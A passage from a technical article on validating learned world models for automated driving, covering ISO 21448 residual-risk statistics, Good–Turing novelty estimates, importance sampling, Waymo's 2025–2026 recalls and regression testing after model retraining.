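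Documenting the scope of a learned simulator is difficult. The makers of a game engine can list the road surfaces and vehicle types they programmed, but the scope of a learned model depends on its training data, and Oefinger and colleagues describe its boundary as statistical. For the van, a manufacturer might declare that the simulator is valid for braking from up to 50 km/h, in daylight, for three seconds. The manufacturer would still need a way to detect scenes that meet this description but are unlike anything in the training data. Oefinger and colleagues say that no general method for this exists yet.

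Regulators are also still working out how to use virtual testing more widely. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* summarises a May 2026 workshop where most participants wanted to build on the rules for automated driving. They had yet to agree on definitions, uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and references to ISO standards.

Wayve contributed to ISO/PAS 34506. Daniel Quirke, who leads the company's policy work on automated vehicles, welcomed the standard but hoped it would "develop further to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". He probably meant learned simulators, given Wayve's own work on GAIA-3, though he did not name them. His remark suggests that the first version does not cover them fully. Wayve and WMG are also developing a framework for assessing simulators used to train and test AI-driven vehicles. Zenzic, a British organisation for automated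 transport, lists the project as DriveSafeSim and says the framework will assess fidelity across operating conditions and by how the vehicle behaves.

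## Estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has found

Even a perfect simulator runs only the scenarios that a person or program gives it. Clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the recommended methods include searching real traffic for new scenarios and testing a fleet over a long period.

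Estimating this risk is the hardest step in the cycle because developers have no scenario to run. They can repeat a known scenario and count the failures. An unknown hazardous scenario moves to area 2 as soon as they find it, so the number of discoveries doesn't directly measure how many remain. Twenty discoveries in a month may mean that the search is thorough or that there are many hazards to find.

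### Unknown to whom

A scenario can be unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle or to a learned model inside the vehicle. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) separates these viewpoints. For each one, it distinguishes "unknown knowns", where the knowledge is available but unused, from "unknown unknowns", where the knowledge is missing. Its examples concern a driverless car among pedestrians.

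| Viewpoint | Unknown known | Unknown unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | They know that people look different, but assume the model recognises everyone | A pedestrian in a reflective costume, which nobody considered |
| Vehicle | The lidar detects a pedestrian, but the software gives priority to cameras that do not | Snow in a region where the developers never prepared the vehicle for it |
| Learned model | It recognises a pedestrian in one image and misses the same person in the next | Clothing that is absent from the training data |

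The four scenario areas classify scenarios by what the engineers know, which can hide a hazard. Engineers know what people in rain capes look like, but a world model's training recordings may not include any if they come from a dry city. The model's encoder might then represent a person in a cape as a stationary object, and no rollout would show that person stepping into the road. If the developers tested the van scenario only with people in ordinary clothes, they would place it in area 1, even though it is hazardous when the person wears a cape.

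Roadworks are just as familiar, yet Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The incidents alone do not show whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault.

Conversely, a model can respond correctly to something no engineer considered, because training is meant to make it generalise. Madala and Do support their distinction with examples rather than measurements, but it matters for statistics. Counting new types of scenario measures what is new to whoever wrote the list of types, whereas counting failures does not depend on anyone's viewpoint.

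### Three divided by the distance

The simplest method counts failures. Suppose that hazardous events follow a Poisson process with a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without an event is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

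*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet, because about 96 deaths would have to occur first.

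The benchmark has barely changed since then. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which lowers the required distance to 272 million miles.

The annex of ISO 21448 contains the same formula with an adjustable confidence level, and the standard sets no minimum level. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in ISO's example at 67%. At that level, the test for road deaths would require about 102 million miles instead of 275 million, but a system exactly at the limit would have a 33% chance of passing by luck.

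Developers also have to decide in advance when the test ends. If a death occurs, they might want to continue to 435 million miles, the distance at which a single death is acceptable under the same 95% standard. But a system exactly at the limit would then have two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against such extensions for this reason.

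### What a clean record assumes

The bound holds only if the rate is constant, events are independent, the system does not change, and test driving resembles later service. Waymo's record shows how hard these conditions are to meet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo considers this too little for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58.

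This is strong evidence that the service has been safer than average human driving on the same kinds of street. It is weaker evidence about the next release, because Waymo pools miles from many software and hardware versions. Waymo reasonably explains that splitting the data would reduce statistical power and that the comparison concerns the overall effect of the service. It uses a separate process to approve each release. If the newest version had driven 10 million of the pooled miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

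The mix of driving also matters. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, and Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Even a long clean record in those cities can't establish an upper limit on the failure rate in snow.

Under these conditions, the bound is useful for a world model because it covers failures whose causes nobody has identified, such as losing track of a pedestrian or being too optimistic about the outcome of a swerve. However, establishing the bound requires a lot of driving.

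### How new the next encounter will be

Developers who cannot drive far enough might instead ask how much of traffic their records have missed. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, answers this for a log of encounters sorted into types. Let $p_x$ be the probability that an encounter belongs to type $x$. The chance that the next encounter belongs to a type that did not occur in the first $n$ is, on average,

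$$U_n = \sum_x p_x (1-p_x)^n$$

Nobody knows these probabilities, or even how many types exist. But the expected number of types that occur exactly once, $f_1$, has almost the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_x n\,p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1} = n\,U_{n-1}$$

For a long log, $U_{n-1}$ and $U_n$ are practically equal, so

$$\hat U_n = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Intuitively, if one encounter is removed from the log, its type is new to the remaining encounters only if that type occurred once. If an invented log of 10,000 encounters contains 40 such types, the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

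The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent draws from the same traffic the car will meet later. Ten thousand encounters on three streets may include few types seen only once and still reveal little about the rest of the city.

The method also gives no information about which scenarios are missing. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, a paper on the statistical analysis of sentences, points out that the method assigns the same probability to every unseen type. The missing 0.4% could be harmless oddities or dangerous events such as children running out from behind vans.

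### From novelty to risk

The failure rate from unseen types is the chance of meeting one multiplied by the chance that the car then fails. If the car fails in 1% of unseen types, the rate is 0.004%, or one failure in 25,000 encounters. If it fails in half of them, the rate is 0.2%, or one in 500, which is four times the limit in the van example.

Developers can estimate the second factor by keeping the 40 one-off encounters out of the training data and testing the model on them, because each was a new type when it occurred. If the model fails in 2, the estimated failure rate from unseen types is 2/10,000, or 0.02%. The test loses its value once developers use the 40 encounters to improve the model.

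With such a small sample, the model could pass all 40 tests and still have a failure rate in new types as high as 7.2%, at the 95% limit. If the finished car had driven through all 10,000 encounters without a failure, the zero-event bound would limit its total failure rate, including unseen types, to 0.03% without any list of types. Good–Turing estimation is therefore most useful when the logs come from human drivers or earlier vehicles and the current system has no such record.

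### The types decide the figure

The same log can give very different estimates, depending on how finely the developers divide it into types. If they split the types further by lighting and road width, the number of types that occur only once might rise from 40 to 600, and the estimate from 0.4% to 6%. If they merge everything into "person near a parked vehicle", no type occurs only once and the estimate is zero. Coverage metrics have the same weakness.

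*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the effect with data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing the data by activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of a sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the data fell into states with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. A similar analysis of 275 hospital admissions gave about the same figure.

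These results show that definitions need care, but they don't provide an estimate for driving. They also measure something slightly different from Good–Turing novelty, because Pal and colleagues calculated them from observed frequencies, which are zero for states that never occurred. Their 95% therefore covers rarely recorded states but not unrecorded ones. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each state by the consequences of a failure, so that a rare state with a pedestrian counts for more than one on an empty road.

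A coarse division also hides differences within a type. These differences matter because, as Patel and colleagues note, learned systems may behave inconsistently on similar inputs.

### Why the last unknowns take so long

Traffic probably has a heavy tail, with a few common scenario types and a very long list of rare ones that together still matter. If all types were about equally common, encounters with new types would quickly become rare. With 1,000 equally likely types, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type falls below 0.005% after 10,000 encounters.

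A simple model makes the probability of the $k$-th most common type proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a > 1$. After $n$ encounters, the log will contain most types with a probability well above $1/n$ and few of those well below it. Adding up the missing types gives

$$U_n \propto n^{-(1-1/a)}$$

With $a = 2$, novelty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of encounters. Reducing it from 0.4% to 0.05%, a factor of eight, takes 64 times as many encounters, or 640,000 instead of 10,000. With the heavier tail of $a = 1.5$, the same reduction takes 512 times as many, or about 5.1 million.

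Corrections have the same problem. If the remaining risk comes from 1,000 equally rare and equally dangerous types of scenario, finding and correcting one of them lowers that risk by 0.1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that a heavy tail may make it too expensive to discover enough unknown hazardous scenarios for high confidence, even if all the available evidence suggests that the vehicle is safe enough.

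### Ten ways to drive less

In a 2025 review written in cooperation with the supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues assess ten approaches against the zero-event test in ISO's annex. Each approach is meant to shorten these distances by replacing some of the driving with an assumption.

| Approach | Where the saving comes from | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing harm into steps | Developers count a frequent precursor instead of rare injuries | The probabilities that link the steps are right |
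| Dividing the hazardous behaviour | They measure the trigger and the response to it separately | Both measurements apply to the current system |
| Redundant channels | Each channel has to meet only a weaker target | The channels do not fail together |
| Lower confidence | They accept a greater chance of passing a bad system | They can justify that chance |
| Sequential testing | A test can continue after a failure | They set the test's limits at least as strictly as the acceptance criterion |
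| Bayesian statistics | Earlier evidence counts towards the result | That evidence still applies |
| High-yield routes | They drive where failures are more likely | They can convert the result back to ordinary traffic |
| Extreme-value analysis | They extrapolate from near misses | Near misses and failures follow the same pattern |
| Virtual road tests | They replay old recordings to a new system | The recordings match what its sensors would have recorded |
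| Scenario-based tests | They skip uneventful driving | The scenarios cover at least as much as road driving |

ISO's example for the first approach is automatic emergency braking. The worked example requires that unneeded braking happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This is stricter than necessary, because most unneeded braking injures nobody. The accepted rate of braking, $R_{HB}$, follows from the accepted rate of harm, $A_H$:

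$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(S \mid C)\,P(C \mid E)\,P(E \mid HB)}$$

Here $P(E \mid HB)$ is the chance that unneeded braking happens where it could cause harm, $P(C \mid E)$ the chance that nobody can then prevent the collision, and $P(S \mid C)$ the chance that the collision is severe enough to count. If these are 20%, 10% and 50%, one in 100 cases of unneeded braking causes harm. The accepted rate of unneeded braking is then 100 times higher than if every case caused harm, and the test is 100 times shorter.

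The entire saving comes from the three probabilities, which can depend on the system. For example, a planner that follows the car ahead closely changes which situations arise. If $P(E \mid HB)$ is really 40%, the accepted rate is twice as high as it should be, and a longer test against that rate would not reveal the mistake.

### Separating the trigger from the response

The second approach suits a world model better, because it divides the work between the road and the test track. The expected rate of hazardous behaviour is the rate of the trigger multiplied by the chance that the car responds wrongly:

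$$\mathbb{E}[HB] = P(HB \mid \text{Trigger}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{Trigger}]$$

In the van example, the acceptance criterion was one collision per 10 million km. A direct zero-event test would take 30 million km, but developers can drive much less if they stage some of the tests. Suppose they drive 1 million km and count 100 dangerous encounters with pedestrians who step out from behind a vehicle. With 97.5% confidence, such encounters happen at most 1.22 times per 10,000 km. To meet the criterion, the car may fail in at most 0.082% of them. About 4,500 staged encounters without a failure would show that it meets this limit, again with 97.5% confidence. The two error probabilities add up to at most 5%, so the combined result holds with at least 95% confidence.

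The calculation covers only this one trigger, so the developers are now testing known scenarios instead of unknown ones. They could choose a broader trigger, such as "something enters the car's path", which would include objects that nobody has named. But then the staged tests would have to contain those objects in the same proportions as on real roads, and nobody can stage an object they have not thought of. A broader trigger therefore requires more evidence from real traffic, which reduces the saving.

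When estimating frequencies, developers must also account for the statistical dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Suppose low sun affects 5% of driving and children cross near a school in 2% of it. Multiplying these gives 0.1% for the two together. But if half of the crossings happen in low morning sun, the true figure is 1%.

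Betschinske and colleagues see the main gap in the use of evidence from earlier systems. If the conditional probability depends on the system, developers have no established method for adjusting a value they measured on its predecessor. They face this problem with a retrained world model unless they can show that the probability does not depend on the system.

### Redundancy and prior knowledge

Two channels that each fail in one of 1,000 encounters would fail together in one of a million if their failures were unrelated. Showing that each channel meets its rate takes about 3,000 encounters per channel, while showing the joint rate directly takes 3 million. But if 1% of each channel's failures have a shared cause, the joint failure rate is about 11 in a million. Assuming unrelated failures is hard to justify for world models that learn from the same recordings, given that the members of Khan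 and Šiljak's ensemble agreed on wrong predictions.

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what the developers believe about the failure rate before the test. With a flat prior, a clean record gives the familiar bound of $3/n$. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on very low rates and gives $1.92/n$. Switching to it would reduce the RAND distance from 275 million to 176 million miles without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the flat prior until developers have an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

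They rate none of the ten approaches as both fully formalised and broadly accepted, and find no alternative that can completely replace road testing. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, but the missing assumptions they identify are specific enough to check.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value analysis lets developers estimate the collision rate from near misses, without waiting for a collision. They measure how close each encounter came to a collision and fit a distribution to the closest cases. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 encounters leave a safety margin below 1.5 seconds, 100 leave less than 1.0 second and 10 leave less than 0.5 seconds. If the number keeps falling by a factor of ten for each half second, about one encounter in 10,000 will leave no margin and end in a collision.

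Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied the method to recordings of ordinary driving. The resulting collision estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a conventional hypothesis test. However, the estimates depended strongly on which measure of criticality the researchers chose.

For a world model, the main danger is a failure that produces no near misses. Suppose the model loses track of one hidden pedestrian in 100, and 2% of hidden pedestrians step out. Then in one of every 5,000 encounters with a hidden pedestrian, the pedestrian steps out and the car fails to slow. In a log of 1,000 such encounters, the model loses track of about 10 pedestrians, but there is an 82% chance that none of them steps out. If none does, the safety margins look normal, and a curve fitted to them cannot predict the failure.

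A measure from inside the system could help. Betschinske and colleagues describe proposals to measure how close an emergency braking system came to intervening wrongly. For a world model, developers could record the lowest probability it assigned to the hidden pedestrian's presence. The 10 lost pedestrians would then appear in the data whether or not they stepped out. Developers would need to be able to read the model's internal state, and the probability would have to decline gradually, because if the model drops people from one step to the next, there is no tail to extrapolate.

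### Making rare events common in simulation

Importance sampling takes the opposite approach. Developers deliberately generate dangerous encounters too often, then correct for the excess. If an encounter $x_i$ has probability $p(x_i)$ in real traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the tests, the estimated failure rate after $N$ tests is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

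In the van example, 2% of real pedestrians step out. If half of the simulated ones do, each of those encounters gets a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. Fifty failures among those encounters in 10,000 tests then give an estimated real failure rate of 0.02%. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about two failures in the same number of tests, too few for a precise estimate.

The correction works poorly for situations that the tests rarely include. Suppose that 0.5% of real pedestrians wait very long before stepping out, and the car always fails to slow for them. If only 0.01% of the tests contain such a wait, each of those tests has a weight of 50. In a sample of 10,000 tests, there is a 37% chance that none contains a long wait, in which case the estimate omits the hazard entirely. Each test that does contain one raises the estimate by 0.5 percentage points. If the simulator never generates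 long waits, no weighting can correct the estimate.

Many studies of scenario-based testing use importance sampling, but Betschinske and colleagues found none that combined it with road testing. They consider the sampling distribution $q$ particularly difficult to choose when many parameters affect the car's behaviour. A learned simulator must also get the outcome of each test right, because the weights correct only for how often an encounter occurs.

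### A list that the model does not share

The zero-event bound applies to a learned world model almost unchanged. It requires representative driving with a fixed system, but no description of what the model has learned. Measuring the trigger and the response separately also works, provided that the developers identify the trigger from something other than the model's own output. If they count hidden pedestrians only when the world model represents them, both measurements omit the pedestrians it fails to represent.

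Good–Turing estimation and some forms of importance sampling need a list of scenario types. The world model's encoder could produce one by sorting millions of recordings into groups of similar internal states, but the fewer differences the encoder distinguishes, the lower the estimated novelty would tend to be. For example, a model that treats a long wait behind a van as an empty road would place both in the same group. In the invented log, such merging might reduce the 40 one-off types to 5 and the estimated novelty from 0.4% to 0.05%. An encoder that ignored every difference would produce a single group and an estimated novelty of zero.

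The list therefore has to come from outside the model. People can define it, or other sensors can supply measurements such as how long a pedestrian was hidden. Developers, and ideally their assessor, should agree on it before they examine the log, and keep it unchanged when they retrain the model. Otherwise a fall in novelty may reflect a coarser list rather than better knowledge of traffic.

An independent list has its own gaps, because people cannot list differences they do not notice, such as a pattern of camera noise that affects only the network. Comparing the list with the model's groups can still show which encounters to examine. Testers should start with those that the list does not cover but that the model groups with familiar ones, because a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would probably not flag them. The list may also be missing a distinction if an encounter it covers is isolated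 among the model's internal states.

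## Keeping the evidence valid after release and retraining

Under Clause 12 of ISO 21448, reviewers check whether the evidence from all earlier steps meets the acceptance criteria, and recommend whether to release the function. For a world model, their recommendation covers one set of trained parameters, used with one planner in one operational design domain. If any of these changes, reviewers need to reconsider whether the function should be released.

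Clause 13 covers the period after release. ISO's aim is to "achieve and maintain" safety, and the scope includes remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions and create a hazard. Developers therefore have to monitor the remote staff and the roads as well as the cars.

### What the fleet has to record

Collisions are too rare to serve as the only warning. A fleet can also record near misses, hard braking, traffic citations, requests for remote help, and sensor readings that contradict a prediction. Developers also need to count ordinary encounters, because ten failures in 100 encounters are far more worrying than ten in a million.

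None of these signals appears if the world model stops tracking a pedestrian who then stays behind the van, so the car also has to store the model's internal state, the plans it compared and the software version. Engineers can then replay the encounter and look for when the tracking stopped.

An incident becomes a known scenario once engineers can describe it in terms that also fit other encounters. They reconstruct the scene, vary its features to see which ones matter, and search old recordings for similar cases. After a correction, the scenario should move from area 2 to area 1 only if the car passes the variants as well as the original scene.

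*世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese column on robotaxi recalls, describes one tool for this, World Engine, from researchers in Hong Kong and their partners. World Engine finds safety-critical scenes in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive simulations and generates variations of them. After a car has driven into roadworks, for example, developers could vary its speed, the position of the cones and the behaviour of other cars.

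### Waymo's recalls over floods and roadworks

Three recalls in 2026 illustrate how hard it is to keep a scenario in area 1. Details of the first two come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Details of the third come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Listed events | What the cars did | Remedy |
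|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (May) | 3,791 | One on 20 April | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop | Restrictions based on weather and maps, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction zones (June) | 3,871 | Six in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, seven near San Francisco on 18 May | Entered construction zones and drove at speed | New software, better handling of planned closures, more remote assistance |
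| Closed freeway lanes (November) | 4,488 | Eight from 1 October to 6 November, three on 9 November | Entered closed lanes | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |

In the flood case, an unoccupied car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its operations the same day. A month later, it suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). The suspension suggests that the first restrictions were not enough.

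In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. Then seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

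Neither filing mentions a world model, and both leave the cause field blank. The construction filing describes two possible errors. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which suggests a perception problem, or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which suggests a planning problem. A car without a world model could make either error.

Any engineer would list floods and roadworks as difficult conditions, but Waymo issued these recalls only after its cars had driven more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Limited exposure partly explains the delay. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, so its many miles on city streets were weak evidence about closed freeway lanes. In the flood case, the car would have passed a test of flood detection because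 it did detect the water, but it then responded wrongly on a faster road.

The events also came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. This is unsurprising when thousands of cars run the same software and many pass the same closed lane. But the zero-event bound on a failure rate assumes independent events. Over a distance in which three events are expected, the chance of seeing none is 5% if events are independent, but $e^{-3/4}$, or 47%, if they always come in groups of four, so a fleet could easily pass the test by luck.

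The November recall followed the June correction, and the first event it lists happened 98 days after Waymo began its return to freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that California barred the company from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. The June software did not eliminate such events, and without figures for freeway mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether it reduced their rate.

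Each correction may have covered only part of the hazard. Measures to stop cars from missing ramp closures did not prevent them from driving between cones, and software for construction zones did not keep them out of every closed lane. Leaving the freeways removes the immediate risk, but it also ends the collection of driverless freeway recordings. Waymo will have to use test tracks, simulation or drives with a safety driver to show that the next remedy works.

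### A new predictor and stopped school buses

An earlier Waymo recall is more relevant to world models because it involved a change to prediction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it covered 3,067 cars that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. It did not cause this problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the car was obstructing the bus and should move on. The feature had been safe only in combination with the old predictor, so testing the new predictor alone might not have revealed the problem.

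Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It does not describe the predictor's design or mention retraining, so the case shows only that a change in prediction can make a previously safe scenario dangerous.

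The correction may also have been incomplete. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the known incidents happened after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator has not yet determined whether the incidents have the same cause.

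### Fewer failures, but different ones

In conventional software, engineers can often limit a correction to a few lines of code. A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so retraining it on hidden pedestrians can also change how it predicts visible pedestrians, cyclists and merging cars.

Suppose developers test an old and a new world model on the same 10,000 scenes, using the same planner. The old model fails in 100 scenes and the new one in 80, but the old model handled 30 of those 80 correctly.

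| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 9,870 | 30 | 9,900 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,920 | 80 | 10,000 |

The 30 scenes are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating image classifiers, measures them as a share of all scenes:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{old correct and new wrong in scene } i\right] = \frac{30}{10{,}000} = 0.3\%$$

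This negative flip rate cannot exceed the new version's failure rate, which makes it hard to compare updates of good and bad models. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides it by that failure rate. The result here is 0.3%/0.8%, or 37.5%, so the update caused more than a third of the new version's failures.

Whether this matters depends on where the new failures are. Suppose 1,000 of the scenes involve a hidden pedestrian. The old version failed in 10 of them, and the new one corrects 5 of those but fails in 25 others. The failure rate with hidden pedestrians triples from 1% to 3%, although the overall rate falls by a fifth.

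Existing restrictions can make the update worse still. If the operator had already excluded the roads where the old version failed, none of its 100 failures would occur in service. In the remaining 9,900 scenes, the old version has no failures and the new one has 30, so the new version is worse on the roads where the cars drive, even though it is better on the full test set.

### Why regressions happen

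Most research on this problem concerns classifiers and language models, so it explains how regressions happen better than it predicts how often they will happen in driving. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that regressions are common when language-processing models are updated. Adding training data does not prevent them. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that training on the old and new data together improved accuracy but led to a high negative flip rate.

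Many flips occur in cases that were already close. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that a slight shift in the model can reverse a correct answer that has only a small lead over the alternatives. In the van example, a fall in the predicted probability from 1.1% to 0.9% barely affects the model's average score, but it crosses the planner's 1% threshold, so the car drives on. The paper adds that confident answers can also flip, for instance if they depended on a spurious correlation.

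Retraining can also make a scene more fragile without changing its test result. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the new model still classifies correctly but can now misclassify after a small disturbance. If the predicted probability falls from 5% to 1.05%, the car still slows in the test, but a little camera noise might keep it from slowing.

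Developers would like to know which scenes an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals that language models produce while answering and found none that works universally. A world model might have a more useful signal, but until someone demonstrates one, developers cannot safely limit retesting to the scenes that look vulnerable.

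In driving, most evidence concerns trade-offs between kinds of failure. After Qu and colleagues' retraining, for example, their simulated car hit fewer pedestrians but got stuck more often. 具身研习社 reports that researchers at Tsinghua University and in Michigan found a similar "seesaw effect", in which safety training improved some scenarios and made others worse. Neither result gives the number of individual flips, so the flip rate for driving world models is still unknown.

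Some training methods can reduce flips by interpolating between the parameters of the old and new models, and others by preserving the old model's lead on answers it had already learned. But keeping the new model close to the old one may also preserve the old model's mistakes, which is a drawback for safety. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that errors in a world model can persist through updates.

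### What carries over to a new version

After retraining, evidence about traffic or the vehicle's mechanics is usually still valid, but evidence about the model's responses is valid only if developers can show that those responses have stayed the same.

| Evidence from the old version | Use after retraining |
|---|---|
| Braking distance on wet asphalt | Still valid with the same tyres and brakes |
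| How often people step out from behind vans | Still valid unless the car's new driving style affects it |
| Known triggering conditions | A starting point, because the new model may have others |
| Passed scenarios | The scenarios are reusable, but the results are not |
| Thresholds and margins for monitors | Developers have to recalculate them from the new model's errors |
| Distance driven without a failure | Valid only with a limit on how many new failures the update adds |

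The last row has a simple mathematical form. The new version can fail only where the old one also failed or where the update caused a new failure. With $r$ as the rate of negative flips in real traffic,

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + r$$

Suppose the old version has driven through 10,000 encounters with pedestrians who step out from behind vans, all without a failure. This record shows that its failure rate is at most 0.03%. The limit in the van example is 0.05%, so the update may add at most 0.02%. Showing that it stays within this margin takes about 15,000 encounters without a new failure, even before allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates. Testing the new version from scratch takes only about 6,000. The old record therefore saves effort only if comparing the two versions takes much less work per encounter than testing the new one alone.

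#### Repeated scenario suites

The most basic check is to rerun every scenario that an earlier version passed, including all past incidents. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* suggests doing this for language models, using a fixed set of critical cases modelled on the regression tests for ordinary software. For Waymo, the set would contain stopped school buses, flooded lanes and gaps between cones, each in many variants.

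A planner that samples possible futures at random can appear to have regressed by chance. Suppose the old and new versions both fail in 10% of runs of a scene. With one run each, there is a 9% chance that the old version passes and the new one fails. Developers need to repeat the runs and compare failure rates. They should also withhold some scenes from the engineers, who would otherwise gradually fit the model to the test suite by using all of it to guide corrections.

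#### Parallel running without control

A new version can run in cars already in service while the old version drives, which is often called shadow mode. The new version receives real sensor data and computes plans but does not control the car. Engineers then look at the encounters in which it would have acted differently from the old version.

This makes the two versions easy to compare. The disagreement is visible even if the pedestrian stays behind the van, whereas a failure becomes visible only when somebody steps out. In the example with 10,000 scenes, engineers would have 80 disagreements to review, with the new version better in 50 and worse in 30. They would not see the 50 scenes in which both versions fail in the same way.

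Parallel running also can't show what would have happened if the new version had been driving. If it had approached the van faster, it would have received different images a second later, and the pedestrian might have behaved differently. As with recordings, engineers can check the new version's predictions only for the action the car actually took, so they need closed-loop tests for other actions.

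#### Staged release

In a staged release, developers first install the new version on a small part of the fleet, then extend it to more cars if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an update adds one failure per 100,000 miles, and each car drives 200 miles a day. Forty cars would have a 43% chance of encountering the failure within a week, and would need more than five weeks to reach 95%. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, the same failure would occur about eight times a day. A short first stage can therefore catch frequent failures and limit the number of people exposed to rare ones, but finding no failures in that stage is weak evidence that rare ones are absent.

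The stage also has to include the right conditions. Cars that test an update during the school holidays will meet few school buses, and those that test it in a dry month will meet no floods.

#### Tests of equivalence

A finding of "no significant difference" between two versions is not evidence that they are equally safe, because a small test will rarely detect any difference. In an equivalence test, developers first set the largest acceptable difference, then must show that the true difference is smaller. If an improvement in safety is acceptable, they only need to show that the new version is not worse by more than that limit, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

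With $b$ new failures and $c$ corrected ones in $N$ independent scenes, the estimated change in the failure rate and its standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/N\,}}{N}$$

For all 10,000 scenes, $b=30$ and $c=50$, so the rate falls by 0.20 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. The fall is at least 0.05 points with 95% confidence, and the update passes. For the 1,000 scenes with hidden pedestrians, $b=25$ and $c=5$, so the rate rises by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.54. The rise is at least 1.1 points with 95% confidence, and the update fails.

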